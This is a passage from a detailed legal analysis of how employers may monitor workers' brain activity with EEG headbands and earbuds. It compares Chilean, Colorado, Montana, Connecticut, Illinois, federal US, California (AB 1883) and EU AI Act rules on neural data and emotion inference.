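Arrieta Cortés told a Santiago Chamber of Commerce seminar that employers must read the data law together with the Labour Code (*Protección de Datos Personales en el Ámbito Laboral*, 2026). The Labour Code doesn't mention brain sensors, but it may currently be a driver's best protection.

The code forbids employers to use their powers in ways that infringe employees' constitutional rights, especially their rights to privacy and honour. Any method of control must suit the employment relationship, apply generally rather than single people out, and respect workers' dignity. Employees can't give up their rights under labour law while the contract lasts, so a signed consent form would not by itself make brain monitoring lawful.

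The Labour Directorate, the government body that interprets and enforces the code, applied these principles to cameras in a 2002 opinion. It accepted cameras that serve safety or production needs, but not those whose only purpose is to watch employees work. By analogy, an employer would find it easier to defend a fatigue alarm than an attention score. The analogy isn't exact, because a camera records behaviour that a supervisor could see.

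Workers can also bring a special claim in the labour courts when an employer violates their fundamental rights. If a worker presents enough evidence to suggest a violation, the employer has to explain its reasons and show that the measure was proportionate. This helps workers challenge brain monitoring because the employer usually has the accuracy data, the access records and the contract with the headband's maker.

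The labour procedure covers privacy and the original guarantee of physical and mental integrity, but the Labour Code refers only to the first paragraph of that guarantee, and the sentence on brain activity is in a later one. A driver's lawyer could cite the amendment to help interpret the older rights, but would be safer basing the claim on those rights. The driver could instead use the same constitutional action as Girardi, which covers the later paragraph, but would lose the right to bring the labour claim over the same facts.

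A government AI bill from 2024 could add a more direct rule. As introduced, it would ban AI systems that assess people's emotional states at work, though Congress may have changed the wording since. The ban might stop earbuds from scoring stress, but it might not cover fatigue or attention, which are not obviously emotions.

### The mine and the office

Chilean law applies to employees in both workplaces, and the constitution's wording is broad enough to cover the mine's scores as well as its recordings. The mine would mainly argue safety, because the Labour Code requires employers to take the measures necessary to protect workers' lives and health. But there is no specific safety exception for brain monitoring, so a court would probably have to decide whether the headband was proportionate.

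Much would then depend on how the mine used the data. I expect a court would be more likely to accept an alarm followed by a paid break than six months of scores in a personnel file. A driver could also argue that cameras, reaction tests or better rosters would be less intrusive. But no Chilean precedent on compulsory headbands settles the question.

The office has a stronger case because its earbuds are optional and managers see only averages. But Ana's manager could work out her score from those averages. If he gave her worse shifts after she stopped taking part, she could argue that the office had penalised her for protecting her privacy. She would need evidence that the two were connected, such as a message about her score or a change in her shifts soon after she stopped.

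Ana and the driver could both go to court without waiting for the new data protection agency. While the case continued, the driver would still have to either wear the headband or refuse it and risk dismissal.

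## Do the neural privacy laws of Colorado and other American states cover employees?

These laws mostly don't cover employees. Colorado was the first American state to pass a privacy law for neural data, but the law protects consumers and excludes people acting as employees. A Colorado truck driver gets more protection from a state amendment on biometric data and from the federal limits on medical examinations at work, though neither was written for EEG headbands. The gap matters because most American employers can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including refusing to wear a sensor.

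### What Colorado protected in 2024

The Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, gives extra protection to "sensitive data". The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added biological data to that category. The bill passed the House by 61 votes to 1 and the Senate by 34 to 0, according to the General Assembly's official record, *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024). The governor signed it on 17 April 2024, and it took effect on 7 August.

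The bill defines biological data as data that comes from measuring or analysing a person's body or its functions, including "neural properties", and that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". This category includes neural data, which the bill defines as information that comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. Because it includes the peripheral nervous system, the definition probably covers Meta's muscle-sensing wristband as well as EEG.

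It is unclear whether the condition about identification also applies to neural data. Law360's *Key Issues Raised by Colorado's Brain Data Privacy Bill* (2024) points out that it might, because neural data is a type of biological data. On that reading, earbuds that track attention would fall outside the law unless someone used the recordings to identify the wearer.

The bill's opening findings favour a broader reading. They list biological data and neural data separately and attach the condition only to biological data. According to the findings, neural data always contains information that may link it to a person, and their concern about what it reveals about health and emotions has little to do with identification. But findings only help to interpret a law, and the binding text is less clear. Law360 also questions whether the definition covers conclusions that software draws from a recording,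 such as a fatigue score.

Where the law applies, a company needs opt-in consent before it collects neural data. *Section 6-1-1303* of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It excludes agreement obtained through deceptive design or through broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated matters. Guido Girardi's acceptance of Emotiv's terms in Chile might not have met that standard. Before using the data, the company must also assess whether the benefits justify the risks.

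Legislators wrote in their findings that people who agree to a narrow use of their data are unlikely to know how much they are sharing, and that a device can collect information the wearer didn't know existed. They nevertheless made consent the main safeguard.

### Who counts as a consumer

All of these protections cover only "consumers", whom the Colorado Revised Statutes define as residents "acting only in an individual or household context". The definition expressly excludes job applicants and people acting in an employment context. The Colorado Attorney General's guidance page, *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*, confirms this and adds that the act does not apply to data that employers keep as employment records.

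The exclusion covers the most obvious workplace use of neural data. In Law Week Colorado's *New Colorado Law Protects Consumer Biological and Neural Data* (2024), the employment lawyer Zoe Argento gave helmets that detect whether a driver is asleep as an example of technology that collects neural data, but explained that the law would not apply when an employer collected it. Argento said the companies she advises weren't collecting such data from employees, which may help explain why the exclusion attracted little attention.

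The exclusion depends on what the wearer is doing, not on which company holds the data. When a driver wears a headband for work, the law therefore doesn't protect her in relation to its manufacturer either. The same driver would be a consumer if she bought a headband to track her sleep, and the manufacturer would need her consent. Mixed uses are harder to classify. SmartCap's seller promotes its band for commutes as well as shifts, but a driver who wears an employer's band on the way home is arguably not acting "only" in a household context.

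The Privacy Act also generally applies only to organisations that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling personal data. A mine with 200 drivers would fall well below both thresholds even if its drivers counted as consumers.

### Does the biometric amendment cover brain recordings?

Six weeks after signing the neural data bill, the governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024), which does apply to employers. The amendment, in force since 1 July 2025, regulates biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and maps of the face. Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (2024) describes this as the first time the Privacy Act has given employees rights. The amendment covers contractors and interns as well as permanent staff, and it applies to employers of any size.

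An employer may make consent to collecting a biometric identifier a condition of the job for only four purposes:

- controlling access to secure places, equipment and software
- recording the start and end of the working day and of longer breaks
- improving or monitoring workplace safety or security
- protecting the public in an emergency

For other purposes, employees can refuse, and the employer may not retaliate against them. This is much closer to a right to refuse than anything in the neural data law.

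The amendment doesn't mention neural data, so its value to a driver depends on how it defines a biometric identifier. The term covers data from measuring a person's biological, physical or behavioural characteristics if someone could process the data to identify that person uniquely, even if the employer doesn't. For example, according to the employment law firm Littler, facial measurements could count even if software takes them only to see whether the person is smiling.

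By the same reasoning, an EEG recording could count even if the employer only wants to know whether the driver is tired. As Muhaimin and Nagarajan showed, software can often pick one person's EEG out of a known group. An employer could reply that this isn't the same as identifying someone uniquely, and that a headband with two channels provides less data. There is still a good argument that the raw recording is covered, but almost none that a fatigue level of 4 is, because thousands of people could have the same score.

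That difference could matter for a device like SmartCap's, which reportedly discards the EEG after calculating the score. A mine that receives only scores might argue that it never collected an identifier. However, the amendment defines collecting to include capturing data, and a headband has to capture the EEG before discarding it.

The definition of an identifier refers to the characteristics of "a consumer", which the Privacy Act defines to exclude employees. If a court read that literally, the employer rules would cover nobody, so it would probably look for another reading. The exclusion for employment records is a more serious problem for employees. Littler says it apparently exempts employers from the consent rules for biometric information they keep as employment records, which could include whatever a mine puts in a driver's personnel file.

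The attorney general's office adopted rules on the amendment in December 2024, but Byte Back reports that the one on employee consent added no new substantive requirements. Another rule does more to limit repurposing, because it requires an employer that had to get consent to get it again before putting an identifier to a secondary use. If a mine collected EEG to prevent crashes and later wanted to rank drivers by attention, it would have to ask the drivers, who could refuse.

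The amendment also lets employers collect identifiers in ways an employee would reasonably expect from the job description or role. Littler treats this as a narrow exception and mentions security personnel. But the employer usually writes the job description, so a mine could add the headband to it and then argue that every new driver expected to wear one.

### Colorado's AI law from January 2027

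Colorado has also legislated on how employers use scores. Its first AI act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April. In May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

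The new act counts employees and job applicants as consumers, so it gives them rights that the Privacy Act expressly denies them, as the law firm Ogletree notes. It covers software that turns personal data, whether from a brain sensor or a keyboard, into scores, rankings or predictions, when the output materially influences a decision about someone's pay or access to employment.

A fatigue score that contributed to a driver's dismissal would probably qualify, but one that led only to a rest break probably would not, because the act excludes low-stakes decisions such as routine scheduling. Disciplinary warnings and worse shifts are harder to classify.

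Employers must give notice before they use such software, although a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against the worker, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the software played in it. The worker can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, and must consider the available relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the software.

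Those rights are useful, but they fit brain monitoring badly. Workers can have incorrect facts corrected, such as a date of birth, but the act doesn't require employers to correct scores or predictions, such as a driver's fatigue level. If the headband has already deleted the EEG, the reviewer may have little to look at except the score that the driver disputes.

The act doesn't give anyone a right to refuse monitoring. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review rules, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem.

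### Montana, Connecticut and Illinois

States have added neural data to different kinds of privacy law, so protection for workers varies. California goes furthest because its privacy law does cover employees. Montana amended its genetic privacy act, while Connecticut, like Colorado, amended its general consumer privacy law.

| | Colorado (HB 24-1058) | Montana (SB 163) | Connecticut (SB 1295) |
|---|---|---|---|
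| Data covered | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, possibly only when used for identification | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, excluding downstream effects such as pupil dilation | Measurements of the central nervous system only |
| Consent | Opt-in | Express, with separate consent for some further uses | Opt-in |
| Workers | Excluded | Unclear | Excluded |
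| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | 7 August 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

Connecticut's definition is clearer than Colorado's because it has no condition about identification, but it leaves out recordings from muscles and peripheral nerves. Neither difference affects employees, because the law excludes them. A separate Connecticut law requires employers to give written notice before most electronic monitoring. It would probably cover a headband that records brain activity, but it doesn't give employees a right to refuse the monitoring.

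Montana's law leaves employees the most room to argue that they are covered. Its genetic privacy act was written mainly for companies that sell tests to the public, but it does not appear to exclude employees as Colorado's law does. A driver at a mine could argue that her employer needs her express consent to collect her EEG data. Even if she won, the mine might still be able to make consent a condition of her job, a problem that Colorado's biometric amendment partly solves.

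A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 would do more for workers by adding neural data to the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. That act already applies to employers and lets individuals sue, and Littler says it has produced hundreds of class actions. If the bill passed, an Illinois driver could sue an employer over an EEG recording made without written consent. But the act lets employers make that consent a condition of employment, so a driver might still have to sign or leave the job.

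### What federal law adds

No federal statute deals specifically with neural data. In September 2025 three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how companies collect and use neural data, what risks existing law fails to address, and what a national framework should contain. The study would also cover related data, such as heart rate and eye movements, that can reveal mental states. It could include employers' use of such data, but the bill itself would not stop employers from requiring workers to wear brain-monitoring headbands.

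The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a manufacturer promised to delete drivers' EEG data and then kept it to train software, the agency could treat that as deception. Compulsory monitoring is harder for the FTC to act against. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A driver can't easily avoid a compulsory headband, but the mine could dispute whether its drivers are consumers, and it would point to safety as a benefit.

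The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is more promising. It bars employers with at least 15 employees from requiring a medical examination unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A worker doesn't need a disability to rely on this rule, as the federal appeals court that covers Colorado said in *Roe v. Cheyenne Mountain Conference Resort* (1997), a case about a company that made staff report their prescription drugs.

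It is a close question whether a fatigue headband counts as a medical examination. In guidance from 2000, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about a person's impairments or health. The factors it considers include who gives the test, where, with what equipment, and whether the test measures the body's responses to a task. Timing how fast someone runs is not a medical examination, but measuring their heart rate while they run could be. By analogy, a reaction test on a tablet probably isn't a medical examination, but recording EEG during the test might be.

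An employer would argue that the headband test is not a medical examination because it measures sleepiness, which is not an impairment, and involves no doctor. That argument has some merit, since SmartCap's developer trained its software to measure the ability to resist sleep, not to diagnose anything. But an employer's description of a test doesn't determine whether it is a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), another federal appeals court held that a psychological test was a medical examination because its design could reveal mental illness, even though the company said it used the test only to measure personality traits.

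In a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices, the EEOC warned that employers who use them for diagnostic testing, including EEG, may be conducting medical examinations. The fact sheet doesn't bind courts, and the EEOC's leadership changed the following month. No court appears to have decided whether monitoring employees with a fatigue headband is a medical examination.

If the monitoring counts as a medical inquiry, the employer has to justify it. In *Conroy v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (2003), a federal appeals court said an employer may apply a medical inquiry to a whole class of workers, but must show that it serves a vital need, is reasonably effective and is no more intrusive than necessary. Colorado courts don't have to follow that ruling, but under its test a mine would have to produce evidence that its headbands work, which none of Colorado's own laws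 requires.

The ADA also requires employers to keep the results of medical examinations in separate, confidential files, though supervisors may learn about necessary limits on a person's work. Telling a supervisor to take a driver off the road for an hour would fit that exception much better than showing the supervisor a dashboard of everyone's scores.

### The mine and the office in Colorado

Colorado's neural data law does not protect the mine's drivers or the office staff, because they wear the devices as employees. Their main protection under state law is the biometric amendment, which helps them only if a court accepts that EEG recordings are biometric identifiers.

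Even then, the mine could probably keep its headbands compulsory. Fatigue monitoring fits the safety exception, which doesn't require the employer to show that the device is accurate or that a camera wouldn't be enough. The amendment also treats a driver's consent as freely given if it meets the Privacy Act's general definition, even though refusing means losing the job.

The safety exception wouldn't cover using the recordings to set bonuses. Whether it covers discipline is less certain, because a supervisor could claim that punishing tired drivers makes the site safer. The amendment also requires a policy of deleting identifiers once they have served their original purpose. For an alarm in the cab, that could be the end of the shift, so six months of stored EEG would be hard to defend, though six months of scores might not break the rule.

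The office can't use the safety exception, because tracking attention at a desk doesn't prevent accidents. Its staff could therefore refuse the earbuds, and Ana's manager couldn't lawfully give her worse shifts for taking them off. But the amendment doesn't define retaliation, so it is unclear whether the office could pay a bonus to staff who keep wearing them. The team averages that managers receive are not biometric identifiers, even when Ana's manager can work out her score from them.

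Neither Ana nor the driver could sue under the biometric amendment. They would have to persuade the attorney general or a district attorney to act, who could seek penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation. The ADA does let individuals sue after they file a charge with the EEOC. It would help the driver more than Ana, because it restricts examinations that an employer requires and her earbuds are optional.

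## What may employers in California do with neural data?

From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data, even if the employees agree. But a safety clause in the new law may let a mine keep using headbands that detect fatigue, and lawyers already disagree about what the clause means. An older privacy law gives many workers some control over their neural data, but no right to refuse a sensor.

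### Neural data under the consumer privacy act

SB 1223, an amendment that became law on 28 September 2024, added neural data to the "sensitive personal information" that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects. According to Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data*, the definition covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from nonneural data. It therefore covers a driver's EEG but not a fatigue estimate from a camera. The definition also does not include Colorado's confusing condition about identification.

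Unlike Colorado's privacy act, the CCPA protects employees. Its exemption for most data that employers held about their staff expired at the start of 2023. The act applies only to for-profit businesses that pass certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million, so it leaves out government workers and many people at small companies. A mine with 200 haul-truck drivers would almost certainly be big enough.

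Employees of these businesses have several rights, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44 (Umberg)* (2025) summarises. Subject to exceptions, they can:

- find out, by the time collection starts, what the employer collects, why, and how long it will keep the data
- see the specific information the employer holds about them
- ask the employer to delete information it collected from them
- stop the employer from selling or sharing their information
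- limit the use of their sensitive information to certain necessary purposes

The right to limit use comes closest to a right to refuse collection, but it matters only once the employer has the data. If a driver tells the mine to limit its use of her EEG, the mine might have to stop using the recordings to compare drivers' productivity. But if fatigue monitoring counts as a necessary purpose, the mine could keep collecting her EEG for that, and she could not refuse to wear the headband.

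She also has to make the request herself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1221 (Bryan)* (2025) says that 16 other states require businesses to get consent before sharing or selling sensitive information, whereas Californians have to opt out. The campaign group Oakland Privacy told the committee that some employees may be too scared to ask their employer what it collects. Colorado requires consent for neural data but excludes employees, while California covers employees without requiring their consent.

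The CCPA's limits on repurposing data are also fairly weak. A business that wants to use data for an incompatible new purpose must notify people, but the mine could notify its drivers without giving them a choice.

SB 44, a 2025 bill, would have gone further by requiring anyone who makes a brain-computer interface available in California to use the neural data only for its original purpose and to delete the data once it had served that purpose. The bill had no registered opposition when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it, but it did not become law. It might not have covered the mine's headbands, because it defined a brain-computer interface as a system for "direct communication and control" between a brain and a device, and a driver who wears a fatigue sensor doesn't use it to control anything.

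In 2026, legislators also considered a bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data. LAist reported in August that the bill had passed the Assembly and was most of the way through the Senate. It is unclear whether it became law. A ban on sales could stop a headband company from selling drivers' data, but it wouldn't stop the mine from collecting it.

### What AB 1883 bans

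Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The act adds four sections to California's Labor Code, and GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the full text. The act sets no starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gives the same date.

Under the central rule, in section 1581, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool that uses AI on employees to collect neural data, or to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state.

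The act defines neural data almost exactly as the CCPA does, so it probably covers muscle-sensing wristbands as well as EEG. Because the ban applies to collection, a company can't avoid it by using a headband that calculates a fatigue score and then deletes the EEG.

A workplace surveillance tool is any system or device that collects employee data, or helps to collect it, by means other than a person's direct observation. That easily includes headbands and earbuds, but it is less clear that they meet the requirement that the tool use AI. An employer could argue that the electrodes collect the neural data and the AI only interprets it. It could make a similar argument if it recorded the voltages with a simple device and analysed them later with separate software. A court would probably reject both arguments, because the definition covers whole systems and the ban would otherwise apply to almost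 no real product.

AB 1883 defines an employer, regardless of size, as anyone who controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions. This includes labour contractors, the companies that hire through them, and state and local government. The definition fills the main gaps in the CCPA's coverage. But AB 1883 protects only employees, so it doesn't cover a genuinely independent contractor who drives for the mine, and it probably doesn't cover a job applicant who has to take a test in an EEG headset.

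The ban makes no exception for consent. An employer breaks the rule by offering attention-tracking earbuds to volunteers, just as it would by making them compulsory. This removes the problem of bonuses for joining, suspicion of those who decline and quiet pressure to take part, because no such programme is lawful. Employees who would like such earbuds have to buy their own.

The wording may also cover assistive devices. A headset that lets an employee with ALS write emails uses AI and collects neural data. Her employer isn't using the headset on her if she brings her own to work. But if the employer supplies it as a disability accommodation, it fits the literal definition of a surveillance tool, and the act has no exception for it. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since disability law may require the employer to provide the headset.

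The ban on inferring emotion applies to any data source, including faces and voices. Fatigue and attention aren't obviously emotional states, so a camera that detects drowsiness is probably still lawful, but stress is harder to classify.

Section 1583 has an exemption for developing aircraft for the national airspace, and for developing products or services for defence, national security or space. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law or a binding federal contract, so a defence company can't make its accounts staff wear brain-monitoring earbuds just because it has a Pentagon contract. The aircraft part covers development, so an airline couldn't rely on it to monitor pilots on ordinary flights.

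An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the act doesn't specify how to count violations. If the mine commits one violation for each of its 200 drivers, it owes at most $100,000. If every shift counts separately and each driver works 200 shifts a year, the maximum for the year is $20 million.

### How the bill became narrower

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, who introduced AB 1883, had proposed a much broader bill in 2025. That bill, AB 1221, would have regulated workplace surveillance in general. It died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026). AB 1883 was shorter, and legislators then cut it further.

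| | AB 1221, April 2025 | AB 1883, April 2026 | AB 1883 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bans | Neural data collection; emotion and gait recognition; most facial recognition; inferring private matters such as health or politics | Neural data collection; inferring emotion, inferring things from gait, or inferring legally protected activity; most facial recognition | AI tools that collect neural data or infer emotion |
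| Other duties | 30 days' notice, limits on sharing data, and human review before discipline | None of these | None of these |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Safety tools | No general exception | Allowed if they did not collect neural data or make the banned inferences | Unclear |
| Can employees sue? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

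The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored AB 1883, argued that neural data could let employers infer opinions and feelings that workers had not chosen to share, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). Oakland Privacy, which also supported the bill, argued that employers could achieve any legitimate purpose by other means. Bryan told reporters that he wanted to act before the technology became common, to avoid "horror stories," LAist reports.

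Business groups, hospitals and local governments opposed the bill. They wanted to keep tools that detect theft, unsafe driving, calls for help or inappropriate behaviour towards customers, and they feared that the ban on inferring protected activity could make ordinary security cameras unlawful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the business coalition's examples, none of which involved a brain sensor. The neural data ban may have survived when the bans on gait and facial recognition did not because few employers had anything to lose from it yet.

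In 2025, legislators removed neural data from SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, to get enough votes to pass it, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

The Assembly passed AB 1883 by 52 votes to 12 in May 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), senators amended the bill three times between early July and late August, then passed it by 28 to 9. On 30 August the Assembly accepted the amended version, which contained both of the law's most important ambiguities.

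### Does the safety clause allow a fatigue headband?

Section 1581(b) lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. It is unclear whether the condition after "if" also applies to safety tools.

On one reading, the clause permits any tool that ensures safety, as well as any other tool that falls outside the ban. The mine could then keep its headbands. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) treats safety as an exception to the ban. So does LAist's August article, which describes the bill as prohibiting employers from collecting brain data unless they use it for safety.

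On the other reading, the condition applies to everything before it, so a safety tool is lawful only if it doesn't collect neural data or infer emotion. Barnes & Thornburg take this view. The clause would then do little more than confirm that employers can still use ordinary cameras and alarms, and the mine would have to stop using its headbands.

The bill's history favours the first reading. In April, the clause allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to collect neural data. The May version, which the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) summarises, had a similar limit. Legislators knew this would ban fatigue headbands, because the April committee analysis used one, SmartCap, as its example of a tool that collects neural data. They later replaced the explicit limit with much vaguer wording, although they could have kept it if they still wanted to ban the headbands.

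The wording also counts against the second reading. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a law some effect, but on that reading the words "to ensure safety" add nothing, because any tool outside the ban is lawful whatever its purpose.

There are decent arguments against the first reading. When the clause first appeared, the committee said it was meant to clarify that the bill didn't ban surveillance technology in general, and a clause meant as reassurance can repeat what the rest of the law already provides. California courts also tend to interpret employee protections broadly and exceptions to them narrowly. The first reading would exempt the main known workplace use of EEG from a law against collecting neural data at work. It would also let an employer infer emotions for safety reasons, for example by using a camera to look for angry drivers.

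The first reading seems more likely to succeed, but that is far from certain. An employer that relies on it risks having the Labor Commissioner or the courts reject it.

Even on that reading, the mine has to use the tool to ensure safety, which wouldn't include setting bonuses or ranking drivers by attention. As in Colorado, the exception doesn't explicitly require the employer to show that the headband works or that a camera wouldn't work as well. A driver could still argue that a device can't "ensure" safety if nobody has shown that it reduces crashes. The mine would answer that the word refers to its purpose in using the device, not to a guaranteed result.

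The clause also leaves open what the mine may do with a score afterwards. Sounding an alarm or giving the worker a rest break clearly serves safety, but storing scores for six months may not.

### Can employees sue?

Section 1582 makes the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, and public prosecutors responsible for enforcement. But it also says that an employee, the commissioner or a prosecutor "may recover a penalty", either as a payment to the employee or as a civil penalty. This might suggest that employees have a right to sue.

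The California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* reports that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue from the bill. Wilson Turner Kosmo, an employment law firm, also lists only the commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reported in September that the bill let employees sue, but this description may be out of date because it uses almost the same words as the organisation's April article, *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026).

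The hospital association and the law firm are probably right. The May version of the bill contained both the line about recovering a penalty and a separate provision that expressly let workers and their unions sue. When senators deleted that provision, they seem to have left the penalty line behind. The line may still have some effect, for instance by letting an employee receive the $500 if the Labor Commissioner wins the case. But it would be odd for legislators to remove a clear right to sue and rely on half a sentence to preserve it.

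Employees may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers seek many Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, although the state keeps most of the money. AB 1883 is part of the Labor Code and doesn't exclude such suits.

Workers can also sue for violations of the right to privacy that voters added to the state constitution in 1972. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that this right binds private organisations as well as the government. The court weighed college athletes' privacy against the association's reasons for drug testing and upheld the tests. If a driver challenged a compulsory headband, a court would similarly weigh the driver's privacy against the employer's interest in preventing crashes.

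These routes matter because public enforcement may be slow or rare. In its fiscal comments on the May version, the California Assembly warned that enforcement could cost the Labor Commissioner millions of dollars, and noted that the commissioner's office mainly deals with wages, hours and related retaliation. The state's Department of Justice did not expect a significant increase in its own work. The commissioner's office might put its backlog of unpaid wage claims ahead of a few complaints about brain-monitoring earbuds.

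### The mine and the office in California

The safety clause greatly affects the mine's drivers but barely affects the office staff. The table applies the five test questions to AB 1883.

| Question | Mine, if safety is an exception | Mine, if it is not | Office, on either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover workers? | Employees, but not independent contractors | The same | The same |
| Does it cover this data? | EEG is neural data, but the ban doesn't apply to safety uses | Yes, even if the mine receives only scores | Yes, even if managers see only averages |
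| Can the employer make consent a condition of the job? | AB 1883 doesn't stop it | No, because the programme is unlawful | No, and it can't use volunteers either |
| What does the safety exception allow? | At least an alarm and a break; storage and discipline are unclear | No headbands | Nothing, because attention at a desk isn't a safety matter |
| Who can enforce it? | The Labor Commissioner and prosecutors, and perhaps employees | The same | The same |

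If safety isn't an exception, a driver can cite the ban and refuse the headband. AB 1883 has no retaliation clause, but the Labor Code already forbids employers to punish people for refusing to take part in illegal conduct or for complaining to the Labor Commissioner. Even if only public officials can bring a case under AB 1883, a driver the mine fired for refusing could still sue over the retaliation.

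If safety is an exception, the driver is in roughly the same position as one in Colorado. The mine can require her to wear the headband, and she has to rely on the constitutional right to privacy, the federal limits on medical examinations and the CCPA. The CCPA would at least let her see her scores and find out how long the mine keeps them.

SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, would also give her some protection, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely because of an automated score. An employer that relies mainly on a score must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker that it used the score. But in brain monitoring, the reviewer may corroborate the score with the same headband data that produced it, which weakens the protection.

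The office has to end its earbud programme because the employer is using an AI tool to collect neural data. It doesn't matter that the earbuds are free and optional, or that individual scores are hidden from managers. Ana no longer has to worry that taking her earbuds off will reveal her score of 30. She can still buy a pair herself and keep the results private.

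## Do the European Union's AI, data and employment rules stop employers from monitoring brains?

The rules stop some of it. Since February 2025 the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, so a headband that scores stress is probably unlawful. The ban doesn't cover fatigue, so the mine's headbands fall mainly under data protection law. Under that law the mine can't rely on its drivers' consent, but it may still be able to make the headbands compulsory on safety grounds. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, plans to present a new employment law on 15 December 2026. A draft would reportedly let national governments permit some brain monitoring.

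### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans selling or using an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for "medical or safety reasons". The ban applies even if employees consent. National authorities can fine a company that breaks it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

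The Act doesn't define "emotion". Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, give eleven examples, including happiness, anger and shame. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, citing systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Stress and attention appear on neither list. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban help classify both, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

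Suppose the maker of the mine's headband adds a second number to the display, so that the same EEG now produces a fatigue level and a stress level. The legal analysis would go like this:

1. **Is the software AI?** A neural network like SmartCap's clearly is. A fixed formula such as (theta + alpha) / beta may not be, because the Act leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. This applies equally to both scores.
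2. **Does it use biometric data?** The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Brain waves are physiological, so both scores pass this test too.
3. **Does it infer an emotion?** Fatigue is a physical state under the recitals, so the fatigue score falls outside the ban and the analysis stops there. The guidelines treat monitoring stress as something the ban covers.
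4. **Does an exception apply to the stress score?** The guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, and say that general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify. Nor does a system for detecting burnout or depression. The mine would need a specific danger, and would have to show that nothing less intrusive would deal with it.

The law can therefore treat two scores from one recording in opposite ways, although the software may calculate both from much the same band powers. This gives sellers a reason to call a stress score "mental load" and argue that it measures effort. A regulator should look at what the software infers, but that is hard to establish when the developer trained the software on a substitute for the mental state, as is the case for most of these scores.

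Another odd result is that the mine doesn't have to meet the exception's conditions, because a fatigue score needs no exception. The recital mentions accident prevention only as an example, so a company could apparently even use a fatigue score to set bonuses without breaking this particular ban.

Attention is the hardest case. It isn't obviously an emotion, but the guidelines' examples of banned practices include a school using emotion recognition to infer students' attention and interest. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to the office's earbuds. The employer could reply that its software measures concentration without inferring any feeling. The recitals offer some support for this argument, since all eleven of their examples are much closer to feelings than to concentration.

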